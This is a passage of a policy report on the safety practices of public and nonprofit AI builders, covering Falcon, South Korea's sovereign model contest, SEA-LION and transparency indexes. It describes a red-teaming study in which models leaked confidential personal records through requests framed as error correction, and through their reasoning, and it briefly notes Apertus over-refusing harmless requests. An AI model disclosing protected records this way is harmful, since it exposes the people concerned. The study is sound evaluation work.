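In September 2023 TII published Falcon-180B, a model about the size of BLOOM, on stricter terms. Selling access to it as a hosted service required TII's permission, and an acceptable-use policy banned some kinds of misuse, such as exploiting minors or spreading falsehoods to hurt people. TII released Falcon 2 and Falcon 3 in 2024 under a modified Apache licence with a similar policy attached.

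Money and adoption explain these changes better than concerns about safety do. A royalty would have driven businesses to free alternatives, and the hosting rule protected the most profitable use of a model that few people could run themselves. The acceptable-use policy is as hard to enforce as BLOOM's licence.

TII also documented its early models. In its 2023 paper on RefinedWeb, the web dataset behind Falcon, TII described blocking adult and fraudulent sites by address and otherwise avoiding AI classifiers as filters because they might add new biases. It found the text about as toxic as EleutherAI's Pile. In the model cards, TII warns that Falcon repeats stereotypes from the web and advises users to assess the risks before putting it into a product. These documents cover faults such as bias and toxicity but not weapons or cyberattacks, though TII may have run tests it did not describe.

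Falcon-180B was among the strongest open-weight models when it came out, so TII could not easily have argued, as Ai2 and the Apertus team can, that attackers already had better models to download.

### The framework TII promised in Seoul

In May 2024 TII signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 signatories, including Naver and the Abu Dhabi technology company G42. Each agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. They also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not reduce its risks enough, according to The National's *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* (2024).

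Najwa Aaraj, TII's chief executive, told The National that the institute believed in trusted and secure AI and was committed to making its models open-source. The two commitments are compatible, but TII cannot recall published weights, so its testing before release has to be thorough.

TII, Abu Dhabi's public research institute, does not appear to have published the framework it promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with published policies, including Naver and G42, and TII does not seem to be among them. G42, a commercial lab in Abu Dhabi that made the same promise, said its framework sets capability thresholds and provides for independent governance and deployment safeguards.

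TII may have an excuse for not publishing a safety framework. The signatories defined frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and the Falcon models TII released after signing were much smaller than Falcon-180B. But Naver was not at the frontier either, and it published a framework. This failing is not unique to public bodies, since the French company Mistral signed the same commitments and has no full framework.

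### How South Korea scores its entrants

South Korea's science ministry started its competition in 2025 with five consortia, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, as Digital Today reported. The ministry wanted fully domestic models trained from scratch, according to The Investor. Lee Gyu-lee (2026) notes in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that it originally aimed for about 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The entrants are commercial labs and keep their owners, while the state sets the goal and supplies the chips.

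Naver Cloud and NC AI were eliminated in the first round. Motif Technologies then joined the remaining three, and the ministry judged all four in August 2026. It gave up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for the opinions of ten outside experts and 25 for user trials. *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (Choi, Ahn and Seo, 2026) reports the full results.

| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total (100) |
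|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Safety counts, but for very little. Of the 40 benchmark points, 25 came from an international index of general capability and 15 from a test run by South Korea's National Information Society Agency. According to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026), the agency's test covered seven areas: mathematics, knowledge, long texts, safety, reliability, Korean and following instructions. The ministry's reported figures do not include each area's weight. If all seven counted equally, safety was worth about two points out of 100, and safety and reliability together were worth about four.

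Even those points could hardly have changed the outcome. The published figures imply that the best and worst teams were only about 0.7 points apart on the agency's whole test, compared with five points in the user trials. Motif came first on benchmarks but was eliminated, mainly because users found its model harder to use. A team with an extra month would have gained far more by improving its interface than its refusals.

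The experts may have given some further credit for safety. According to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* (2026), they judged strategy, technology, plans and effects on the Korean AI industry, and the ministry praised LG for its attention to trustworthy AI. But LG led the expert scores by only 0.2 points, so any credit for safety was small.

The ministry treats domestic origin much more strictly than safety. It refused to recognise models that were only fine-tuned versions of foreign ones, according to Digital Today, and in the second round the experts checked that every entry met minimum standards of independence. The reported rules set no comparable minimum for safety, so an entrant could apparently offset a poor score on harmful requests with a good one in mathematics.

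These are only the competition's rules, and the companies may test much more for their own reasons. LG and SK Telecom, for example, sell to large businesses that would notice a scandal. However, none of the three remaining teams signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. Naver had signed them and published a framework, but it lost in the first round, and there is no sign that the framework helped or hurt it.

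The criteria for the next round could still change. *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (Seo, 2026) collects proposals from academics and industry for more varied benchmarks, clearer measures of usability and support for the losing teams. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University warned that relying too heavily on the international index would direct the national budget towards scoring well on a foreign leaderboard. Another contributor wanted models that suit Korea's security needs, but nobody in the article asked for dangerous-capability evaluations or a safety threshold.

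### A safety institute that sees models after release

South Korea has a public body that could run such tests, the Korean AI Safety Institute, which the government opened in November 2024. The institute's *AI Safety Assessment* lists priorities that include models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons and models that could evade human oversight. Commercial labs' frameworks cover much the same dangers.

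By August 2026 the institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, some for offensive cyber skills. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) found that it had tested none of them before release. South Korea has no legal or institutional channel for companies to submit an unreleased model. In the United States, by contrast, five companies take part in pre-release tests by a government centre, and the UK's AISI tested an unreleased OpenAI model on a simulated company network.

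This gap is odd because the state has so much influence over the builders. The ministry now lends each remaining team about 1,000 advanced chips, at a rental cost of roughly 40 billion won per team. It could presumably make early access for the institute a condition of that support without a new law. The Swiss builders of Apertus similarly gave federal laboratories copies of their models before publication.

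The institute also kept most of its findings private at first. In December 2025 it published its first evaluation, of Kanana Essence 1.5, a model from the internet company Kakao, which was not in the competition. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reported that Kanana outscored Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3 on several safety benchmarks. Both foreign models were more than a year old by then, so the comparison favored Kanana.

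*'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (Lee Na-yeon, 2026) reported that the institute decided in June 2026 to publish more of its results. The ministry told Money Today that very few governments publish safety results for named commercial models. If the institute follows through, South Koreans will be able to compare companies on safety without relying on the companies' own model cards. Results published after a model's release can still embarrass its developer and warn users, but they cannot prevent the release of dangerous weights.

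### A cybersecurity model made to attack and defend

In July, South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, announced a plan for a Korean cybersecurity model in response to the June 2026 US order on Claude Mythos 5. Bae said the government would train existing sovereign models on security data and finish within the year, according to *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park Chan-kyong, 2026).

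The schedule slipped almost immediately. When the ministry invited bids on 22 July, it set the final evaluation for July 2027 (Bang, 2026, *정부, 보안특화 AI 내년 7월까지 개발*). It offered one team 256 chips for ten months, with a review after five months. The delay was unrelated to risk, so it is not evidence of restraint.

The ministry told bidders it would judge them on technical ability and experience, development goals, and market potential and wider impact. Safety was not a listed criterion, although a panel could consider it under development goals. On 3 September, a group of 32 companies and institutions led by Naver Cloud won the selection to build the cybersecurity model, beating one led by SK Telecom, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026). Naver had earlier failed to build the national general-purpose model.

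The winners plan to adapt Naver's HyperCLOVA X and LG's EXAONE, strengthening one set of skills for attack and another for defence (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *네이버클라우드, 정부 보안 특화 AI 사업자 선정…공격·방어 '투트랙' 개발*). They will train the two models on the same security data in different ways, then check each against the other (Park Jin-hyung, 2026, *네이버-LG, 18일 보안 특화 AI 개발 착수…“세계 1위 도전”*). They hope to make the best cybersecurity AI in the world.

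A model that can attack is useful to defenders because it can find a hospital's or a power company's weak points before a criminal does. But attackers could use the same skill to do harm, so how the model is released matters more than for almost any other model in the Korean programme. Lee Gyu-lee (2026) reports in *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year* that Bae had described the project as one for the public sector. Yet according to the invitation to bidders, issued two days later, the project aims for an open-source release and will spread the model throughout the country's security industry.

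The ministry could reconcile these aims by publishing only the defensive model or by screening users. If it published both models, it would release the kind of skills that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview from the public. The plan is also the opposite of Moonshot's data filtering, because the Korean builders are deliberately adding cyberattack material.

Kim Seung-joo (2026), in *보안 특화 AI, 우리가 만들려는 것은 '모델'인가 '역량'인가*, supports the project but doubts whether the government has chosen the right goal. Kim, a professor of information security at Korea University, compares building a single model to training one star footballer when the country needs a good team. Kim argues that a defence able to combine the best available Korean and foreign models will outlast any single model, because today's leader may fall behind within six months. South Korea would still need its own model for secret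 work and in case foreign suppliers cut it off.

According to Lee Gyu-lee, the South Korean government has set aside 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) for a larger programme to develop a Korean frontier model from March 2027, one month after it is due to choose two finalists in the existing competition. In August the competition's best entrant scored 47 on the international capability index, while Claude Opus scored 63. That gap makes severe harm from the present entrants less likely, but it would be a weak reason to have no pre-release testing once a frontier programme starts to succeed.

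### The safety SEA-LION inherits

Unlike South Korea, AI Singapore now builds its SEA-LION models mostly on other developers' weights, although it trained the first ones itself. GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* lists SEA-LION versions built on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and the Swiss Apertus.

*SEA-LION* describes how version 3 was built. The developers continued pretraining small Llama and Gemma models on text in several languages, trained them to follow instructions, adjusted them towards preferred answers, and merged the weights of different versions. The resulting models cover 11 languages, including Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Tamil, and anyone may download them.

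A model built on another developer's model inherits some of its safety work. If Google filtered something out of Gemma's training data, a SEA-LION model built on Gemma would also start without that knowledge. Gemma's refusals are less likely to survive AI Singapore's further training. Merging models could restore some of the lost refusals or weaken them further. The builders would have to test the model before and after adaptation to find out how much survives, because a description of the method isn't enough to tell.

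On its model cards for versions up to the third, AI Singapore warned that it had not aligned the models for safety and told developers to do their own safety training. The warning is admirably plain, but this approach leaves the safety work to people with fewer resources. Small businesses are among the intended users, and they are the least likely to run a safety project before launching a chatbot.

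Responsibility for safety can then be spread across several builders, each of which can reasonably assume that another handled it. Google built Gemma, AI Singapore adapted it into a version of SEA-LION, and others built the Indonesian model Sahabat-AI on SEA-LION. According to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*, the 38 million monthly users of the payment app GoPay have access to an assistant called Dira.

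Models can also inherit licence terms from the models they are built on. SEA-LION versions built on Llama or Gemma carry Meta's or Google's terms, which prohibit a list of uses, while those built on Apertus start from a model whose licence has no such restrictions. A Southeast Asian company that adopts a regional public model may therefore have to follow an American company's usage rules.

### Tests and filters in regional languages

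AI Singapore's most distinctive safety work concerns language. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues point out in *SEA-SafeguardBench* that many multilingual safety tests are machine-translated from English. Such a test can show whether a model recognises a bomb recipe in Thai, but it won't cover local insults, regional rumours or scams found in only one country.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) contains 13,830 prompts and 7,810 responses on 1,338 cultural topics, all approved by native speakers. Across the 20 models tested, filters that did well on English safety tests consistently did worse on Southeast Asian languages and subjects. A business that bought a well-regarded English-language filter could leave its Burmese or Filipino customers with weaker protection without noticing.

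The Apertus team found a similar weakness in Serbian. SEA-LION's builders have looked at more languages but a narrower set of dangers. Their benchmark measures whether a filter recognises harmful text, not whether a model could help someone carry out an attack.

In 2026 the team also released its own filters for the region. *SEA-Guard* (2026) describes how language models wrote and labelled the training examples, about 870,000 for each language, because no suitable data existed. This was a practical solution, but models that misunderstand a local taboo may label it wrongly, and the new filter will learn the mistake. The benchmark approved by native speakers is therefore a useful check.

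The filters are separate programs, like Ai2's WildGuard. A bank can run one in front of SEA-LION to block harmful requests, but a malicious user who downloads SEA-LION can leave it out, so the filters mainly protect the customers of honest businesses.

Singapore's government has also tested SEA-LION alongside foreign models. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a regulator that also promotes the country's technology industry, worked with institutes across the region to look for cultural stereotypes in everyday use. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* describes how participants red-teamed SEA-LION, Claude, Llama and Cohere's multilingual model Aya in English and regional languages. The report lists SEA-LION as a base version, so comparing it directly with finished assistants such as Claude would be unfair.

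The exercise was still good practice because a public body applied the same test to its country's own model and to foreign competitors. But it covered only bias, and IMDA did not present passing it as a condition for releasing SEA-LION.

### What a sovereignty mandate rewards

Protection in local languages is the best evidence that a sovereignty mandate can improve safety. A commercial lab earns little from Lao or Khmer speakers, so it has little reason to learn which insults or frauds are common in those languages. AI Singapore's project exists to serve those speakers. In South Korea, the telecoms company KT has done similar work with a test of 14,135 samples that includes rental fraud, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KT Unveils Korea-Specific AI Benchmark Covering Rental Fraud and Dokdo Dispute*. KT's test shows that a large enough home market can also pay for this work.

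Severe risks fit the mandate less well. The danger from a weapon or computer virus doesn't depend on the model's language, and testing models for these risks doesn't make a government more independent. In South Korea, the ministry directly rewards domestic origin, capability and usefulness, and gives safety a few points at most. Its originality rule also excludes fine-tuned foreign models, so entrants can't start with weights that another developer has already trained to refuse harmful requests. Singapore can use such weights because it defines sovereignty by how well a model serves the region.

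Competition also discourages delay, because a Korean team that postponed its model to investigate a worrying test result would risk missing the next evaluation and losing its chips. The cybersecurity project shows how one country's caution can increase the danger elsewhere. The US government restricted a model partly because of its hacking skills, and South Korea then paid for another model with such skills. This makes sense for South Korea, which cannot defend its power grid with a model that a foreign government may switch off. But as more governments reason this way, more organisations will hold models with hacking skills.

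Public money brings a kind of accountability that private investors don't provide. The Korean ministry first named only the teams that had advanced in August. Two days later, after complaints about secrecy in a publicly funded project, it published the top scores. It released every team's scores the following week, after Motif had asked for them and the other teams had agreed. Lee Gyu-lee also describes Bae defending the programme at the National Assembly's annual audit. Citizens and legislators could use the same pressure to demand safety tests, but in this case the people applying it wanted to know whether the contest was fair and the money well spent.

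A government that pays for a model may want to influence its output. Supporters of regional models can present this as an advantage. A researcher told the South China Morning Post (*Singapore builds ChatGPT-alike to better represent Southeast Asian languages, cultures*) that less reliance on Western models could "align better with national or regional interest". But a government's interest can differ from the nation's, and a model that avoids criticising officials would serve only the government.

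Some of the region's safety research touches on this problem. Tasawong and colleagues include culturally sensitive political speech among the concerns a filter should account for, and *SEA-Guard* treats local regulations as part of safety. Thailand imprisons people for insulting the monarchy, so a filter trained to treat violations of Thai law as harmful could block a lawful discussion in Singapore or a legitimate protest in Bangkok. KT's test covers the dispute over Dokdo, islands that South Korea controls and Japan claims. A Korean and a Japanese official would probably disagree about which answer is safe.

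None of this shows a government telling a builder what its model may say. These researchers have good reasons to study political speech, since a filter that misclassifies it will block too much as well as too little. But censorship and cultural sensitivity can look the same in a safety score. Native speakers could tell them apart only by reading the individual prompts and labels, so publishing those gives the public a much better check than publishing the score alone.

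## The same measures applied to all builders

Most of what outsiders know about a noncommercial model comes from its builder, who also chose the tests. A few outside researchers have applied the same measures to several builders. Noncommercial builders do very well on disclosure, but in the one broad behavioural comparison that includes several of their models, most of those models were worse at protecting personal records than models from Google and Meta.

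### A hundred yes-or-no questions

A Stanford-led group of university researchers started the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023. It measures how much each builder tells the public about its main foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many purposes. Builders can earn one point on each of 100 indicators. In the first two editions, 32 indicators covered the resources behind a model, such as data, labour and computing. Another 33 covered the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 35 covered its distribution and use. Two researchers score every indicator separately and settle their disagreements, and the builder can then contest the result.

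A builder earns a point for disclosing enough, whatever the disclosure reveals. An alarming test result counts as much as a reassuring one.

For the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, in 2023, researchers searched for public information themselves. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that Meta's Llama 2 ranked first and Amazon's Titan Text last. In 2024 the researchers instead asked builders to submit reports, which could include information that was not yet public. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* that builders disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, so the higher scores that year partly reflect the new method.

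| Builder | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience (BLOOMZ), then BigCode (StarCoder), both with Hugging Face | 53 | 85 | Not scored |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 |
| Average of all builders scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

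BLOOMZ came within a point of the top score in 2023, and StarCoder had the highest score in 2024, including all 32 points for resources. StarCoder's builder, BigCode, was the only one to score on who created the training data, its copyright and licence status, and the personal information in it. Two companies led BigCode, so its score is weak evidence of how legal form affects disclosure, but it shows how much a project set up for open research can disclose.

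In 2024, builders of closed models did better than builders of open models at describing risks and safeguards and at explaining how they enforced their usage policies. Several builders of open models did not describe their models' risks.

### Why company scores fell in 2025

The researchers rewrote the index for 2025 with 55 new indicators, keeping only nine unchanged and raising the standard for several others. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 to just under 41.

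Tougher questions explain part of the drop, but IBM faced the same questions and rose to 95, the highest score in the index's history. Some companies also disclosed less than before. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and did not publish a technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Mistral fell from 55 to 18, and its main model was now closed. OpenAI no longer named the company that supplied its computing. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

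Several companies explained why they withheld information. Anthropic said the information for 27 indicators was proprietary. Google said exact computing figures could help attackers and help competitors work out its methods. A university consortium has less reason to fear competitors, which may be the simplest reason noncommercial builders disclose so much.

IBM's score shows that a company can have a commercial reason to disclose. The four companies that sell models mainly to other businesses averaged more than twice the score of the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building a product on someone else's model takes on the model's risks, so it asks for more information. Hansmann's argument for nonprofits depends on buyers being unable to check what they are getting. But IBM's customers can at least demand documents, and they seem to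 get them even though IBM is not a nonprofit.

The 2025 edition scored only companies. Wan and colleagues excluded nonprofit and academic builders, saying their practices "naturally differ" from those of profit-seeking companies. This leaves Ai2, EleutherAI and the Apertus team without a score. Ai2 and the Apertus team would have gained points for releasing their training code and for describing their data well enough for others to reproduce it. IBM was the only one of the 13 companies to do either, and it did both.

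They would have lost points on other indicators. Some cover how many people use a model, how often the builder enforces its usage policy and what misuse it has seen. A builder that gives away its weights mostly cannot know these things. Seven companies published thresholds at which they would consider a risk too high, while Ai2 has published none and the Apertus team keeps its detailed test criteria private. But only four of the 13 companies tested their model's risks before release and reported the results at release, so many would have struggled to match Ai2 on that point.

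### Why an openness score is not a safety score

Two other indexes cover noncommercial builders but measure openness. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Openness Index that rates how freely people can use a model and how much its builder reveals about the data and training. Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands run the European Open Source AI Index, which grades models on factors such as data, code, documentation and licence. Ai2's Olmo has ranked at or near the top of both.

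Company models often do badly by such standards even when anyone can download them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. It praises the Swiss for releasing their model's weights, data and training code. In the 2025 Transparency Index, the five companies with open-weight models scored higher on average than the eight with closed ones, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta finished in the bottom half.

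A high openness score means that outsiders can inspect a model, and Goodfire's work on Olmo shows how useful that can be. It doesn't mean that anyone has inspected the model or that it is safe. A model that helps anyone who asks for malware could still get full marks if its builder published every document, line of code and intermediate version. Some precautions reduce openness and would normally count against a model in an openness ranking. EleutherAI withheld the biology papers it had filtered out, Meta limited who could download OPT-175B, and BigScience's licence banned certain uses.

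### Twelve models with the same confidential records

*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) gave twelve open-weight models the same task in November to compare their behavior. The study comes from Idiap, the Swiss institute that red-teamed Apertus. Six of the models came from noncommercial projects. These were two sizes each of Apertus, Olmo and EuroLLM, a European model that universities and companies built with public support. The other six were two sizes each of Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 4. All twelve are downloadable and small or medium-sized, so this comparison is much fairer than one with Claude or ChatGPT.

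Each model acted as an assistant for a hospital, an employer, a tax office, a health insurer or a municipal social service. Its instructions contained invented records of three people, including their diagnoses and social security numbers. They also told the model to give personal data only to the person concerned. A user, logged in as one of the three, then tried to get another person's data with ordinary requests of one or two sentences. The rule was in German, French or Italian, and the user wrote in one of those languages or in English, Romansh or Swiss German.

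Some requests for the data were direct, while others presented disclosure as routine error correction. The table gives each model's failure rate, as a percentage of cases, on these tests and three others.

| Model | Direct request for records | Indirect request for records | Removing an author's credit | Swiss history | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 26 | 96 | 54 | 75 | 28 |
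| Apertus 70B | 4 | 95 | 70 | 22 | 12 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 23 | 70 | 59 | 28 | 10 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 8 | 62 | 64 | 24 | 20 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 60 | 76 | 48 | 90 | 10 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2 | 27 | 68 | 83 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 27 | 77 | 69 | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 10 | 80 | 25 | 15 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4 | 87 | 67 | 79 | 8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0 | 66 | 87 | 56 | 27 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0 | 1 | 86 | 43 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 0 | 91 | 7 | 0 |

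Most models usually refused direct requests, but they differed sharply on indirect ones. The smaller Apertus model disclosed the protected record in 96% of cases and the larger one in 95%, while Gemma almost never did. Commercial models did not always do better, since both Qwen3 models did worse than the larger Olmo.

Otroshi Shahreza then extended the rule with a sentence that specifically banned this kind of disclosure. The addition cut Qwen3 32B's failure rate from 66% to 21%, but Apertus still failed in 93% and 88% of cases. An organisation using Apertus could not have fixed the problem by writing clearer instructions.

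In its builders' own tests, the smaller Apertus model also declined about four in five harmless requests that looked harmful. It was therefore too cautious with some requests and too forthcoming with others, probably because its training taught it to avoid subjects that sound dangerous, and a question about an administrative record sounds harmless.

Even the models that did not disclose the records revealed facts from them. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.3 70B were right 96% and 81% of the time when they answered yes-or-no questions about whether another person was older than the user. A filter that looks for names and numbers would not catch these one-word answers.

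Some models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and this caused further leaks. The reasoning version of Olmo 3.1 32B almost never disclosed a record in its final answer, but half of its replies disclosed one when the reasoning was included. The figure was 3% for Gemma 4 31B and 87% for Apertus 8B. These leaks matter because some services display the reasoning or keep it in logs. An instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning did not significantly reduce these leaks for any model.

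The study has limits. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the test material, and another AI model checked the translations, but no native speakers did. The written rule was also each model's only defence, whereas a well-run hospital would keep other patients' records out of the conversation. But the gap between 95% and 1% is far too large for awkward translations to explain, and the same pattern appeared in every language.

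### Where the ranking changes

The noncommercial models did better than the company models at refusing to remove an author's credit. Otroshi Shahreza gave the models invented articles, literary texts and computer code with the author's name and rights attached, and asked them to reproduce or adapt the work without the credit. The company models complied in 67–91% of cases and the noncommercial models in 48–70%. Gemma 4 31B, which was the best model at protecting records, complied most often.

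The advantage, which might be expected of builders who care about consent and copyright, largely disappeared when the operator's instructions included a copyright policy. Gemma 4 31B's rate then fell from 91% to 19%, while Apertus 70B's stayed at 70%. Gemma seems to do what the user wants unless the operator forbids it. Apertus's failure to follow the operator's policy is the same weakness that let it disclose the records.

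The scoring may also have overrated weaker models. A reply counted as a failure only if it kept at least 60% of the work's main facts and 40% of its length, so a model could pass because it did the task poorly.

The history test was about a programme in which the Swiss foundation Pro Juventute took about 600 children of the Yenish minority from their families between 1926 and 1973. A model failed if it did not mention that the children had been taken away or placed elsewhere. Of the two Swiss public models, Apertus 70B did fairly well, failing 22% of the time, while Apertus 8B failed 75% of the time. Gemma 4 31B did better than both, failing 7% of the time.

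Apertus 8B could often recall the facts, but its answers depended on how the question was worded. It failed every time the question used the programme's official name, which sounds like a charity's, but only 28% of the time when asked what had happened to Yenish children. Olmo had the worst results, and its smaller version may never have learned the history.

The stereotype test asked models which of two people in a story was to blame when the story gave no evidence either way. Apertus 8B picked the stereotyped person in 28% of cases and Qwen3 32B in 27%, while Gemma rarely or never did. These figures are less reliable than the others because the test reused a small number of stories, so its 896 pairs of questions carried about as much information as 60 independent ones. On the part of the test where the study tried it, an instruction to treat everyone equally reduced Apertus 8B's rate from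 24% to 5%, so operators can at least reduce this bias.

### How Olmo compares in Ai2's own tests

Ai2 ran its safety benchmarks on company models as well as on Olmo, but it is easy to compare the wrong versions. Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B can answer directly or write out its reasoning first, and Ai2 tested the two modes separately. Olmo has separate models, Instruct for direct answers and Think for reasoning. When answering directly, Qwen refused 26% of WildJailbreak's harmful requests. The larger Olmo Instruct is the closer match and refused twice as often, although its figure comes from the stage before its final training. The larger Olmo 3 Think also refused 26%, so comparing it with Qwen's direct answers would make the two seem equally safe.

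Olmo had an advantage, however, because Ai2 had trained it on data from the same project as the test. As far as outsiders can tell, Alibaba had not trained Qwen on that data. The result shows that Ai2's safety training worked on the kind of attack it was designed for, but it doesn't establish that Olmo is safer than Qwen in general.

### What the comparisons cannot separate

Model size affects behaviour but cannot explain the Idiap results. The larger Olmo and Qwen3 models disclosed records less often than the smaller ones, though the larger Olmo was also a newer version. Apertus barely improved with size. Gemma 4 12B, with about a sixth of the parameters of Apertus 70B, resisted nearly every indirect request. Age does not explain the gap either, since both Llama models, which Meta released in 2024, did far better than an Apertus version from July 2026.

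Post-training is a more promising explanation. The Apertus team published a version of each model after each stage of training, so Otroshi Shahreza could test them separately. The 8B model disclosed records in 71% of indirect requests after supervised fine-tuning, 82% after reinforcement learning and 97% after preference training. After the last stage, which trained the model to follow the Swiss charter, the rate was 96%, even though the charter includes an instruction to protect personal information.

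Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for answers that a checker marked as correct, and the final part of preference training rewarded helpfulness. Both could plausibly teach a model to correct a user's mistake, although the study's design cannot prove that they did. Researchers could look for the cause in Apertus only because its builders had published the intermediate versions. Google has not described in comparable detail how it trained Gemma to resist, or how much that cost. The comparison therefore can't show whether the Swiss team lacked the money to prevent the problem or did not look for it.

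The language of a test can make a weak model appear safe. Qwen3 8B disclosed records in 53% of indirect requests in Romansh, a language with few speakers, compared with at least 82% in every other language. EuroLLM 22B's rate in Romansh fell to 18%. Otroshi Shahreza suggests that these models may understand Romansh less well. Apertus, whose builders included tens of thousands of Romansh examples in its post-training, disclosed records in 93% and 96% of cases. The Apertus team aims to serve small languages, and its success probably made the model easier to exploit in those languages.

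The choice of tests also has a large influence on the ranking. The Apertus team had dealt with privacy mainly by removing personal details from the training data, which does not protect records that a hospital later gives the model. Its manual review before release covered five languages, but not Romansh or Swiss German. The team did use HarmBench, on which Apertus 70B did better than Llama 3.3 70B. In the Idiap test, Apertus 70B disclosed protected records in 95% of indirect requests, compared with 10% for Llama 3.3 70B. Both results can be correct, because refusing to help with a crime and keeping a patient's diagnosis confidential are different skills.

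## Whether the mandate explains the differences

Noncommercial builders publish far more than commercial labs about how they make their models, but most test less for severe dangers, and hardly any have withheld a model because of risk. The lack of a profit motive may explain these differences. Other factors could also explain them: noncommercial models are weaker and more open than the best commercial ones, their builders have less money, and the strictest laws do not yet apply to them.

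The table compares the main cases with four commercial releases. Hazard tests here check whether a model could help with serious harm, such as weapons, cyberattacks or propaganda, so tests for bias and toxicity do not count. "None reported" means the builder published none, though it may have run some privately.

| Builder and model | Hazard tests before release | Outside testers | Training data disclosed | Release form | Withheld or delayed |
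|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 | Propaganda, between stages | Four research institutions | No | Open weights, in stages | Nine months |
| BigScience, BLOOM | None reported | None reported | Documented in full, shared in part | Open weights, some uses banned | No |
| EleutherAI, GPT-NeoX-20B | None reported | None reported | Yes | Open weights | Seven days, to thank donors |
| EleutherAI, filtered models | Biology | UK's AISI, as a partner | Yes, except the removed documents | Open weights | Only the removed documents |
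| Ai2, Olmo 3 | Multiple-choice test only | None reported | Yes | Fully open | No |
| Swiss universities, Apertus 1.5 | Nine kinds of risk | Three organisations | Yes | Gated download | No |
| TII, Falcon-180B | None reported | None reported | In part | Open weights, some uses banned | No |
| South Korea's entrants | A few points in the scoring | State institute, after release | Varies by company | Varies by company | None reported |
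| AI Singapore, SEA-LION | None reported | State regulator, for bias | In part | Open weights | No |
| *Meta, OPT-175B* | None reported | None reported | Mostly existing public datasets | Largest version for approved researchers | Largest version restricted |
| *OpenAI, gpt-oss* | Yes, on versions trained for misuse | No outside oversight of the decision | No | Open weights | Delayed for more tests |
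| *Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro* | Hacking | None reported | No | Open weights | No, but hacking material removed |
| *Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5* | Weapons, hacking, AI research | Governments, METR and companies | No | Hosted service | Mythos only for trusted partners |

### Testing, disclosure and restraint without profit pressure

If profit pressure is the main obstacle to safety, builders without owners to pay should do better on testing, disclosure and restraint.

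Public and nonprofit builders do not do better on testing. BigScience, TII and AI Singapore reported no hazard tests, while Anthropic and OpenAI, which face intense commercial pressure, did the most testing. Public and nonprofit builders compare better with companies that give away their weights. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models about as capable as OpenAI's gpt-oss within weeks of it and presented no comparable evaluations. The Apertus team published a much fuller review than either company, though its model was weaker.

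The content of a builder's mandate seems to matter more than the absence of owners. EleutherAI, whose stated mission includes alignment research, ran more demanding experiments on hazardous knowledge than any other noncommercial builder. BigScience's charter and its work both concentrated on consent, diversity and openness. However, the set of cases is small, and people who write safety into a mandate would probably have done safety work anyway.

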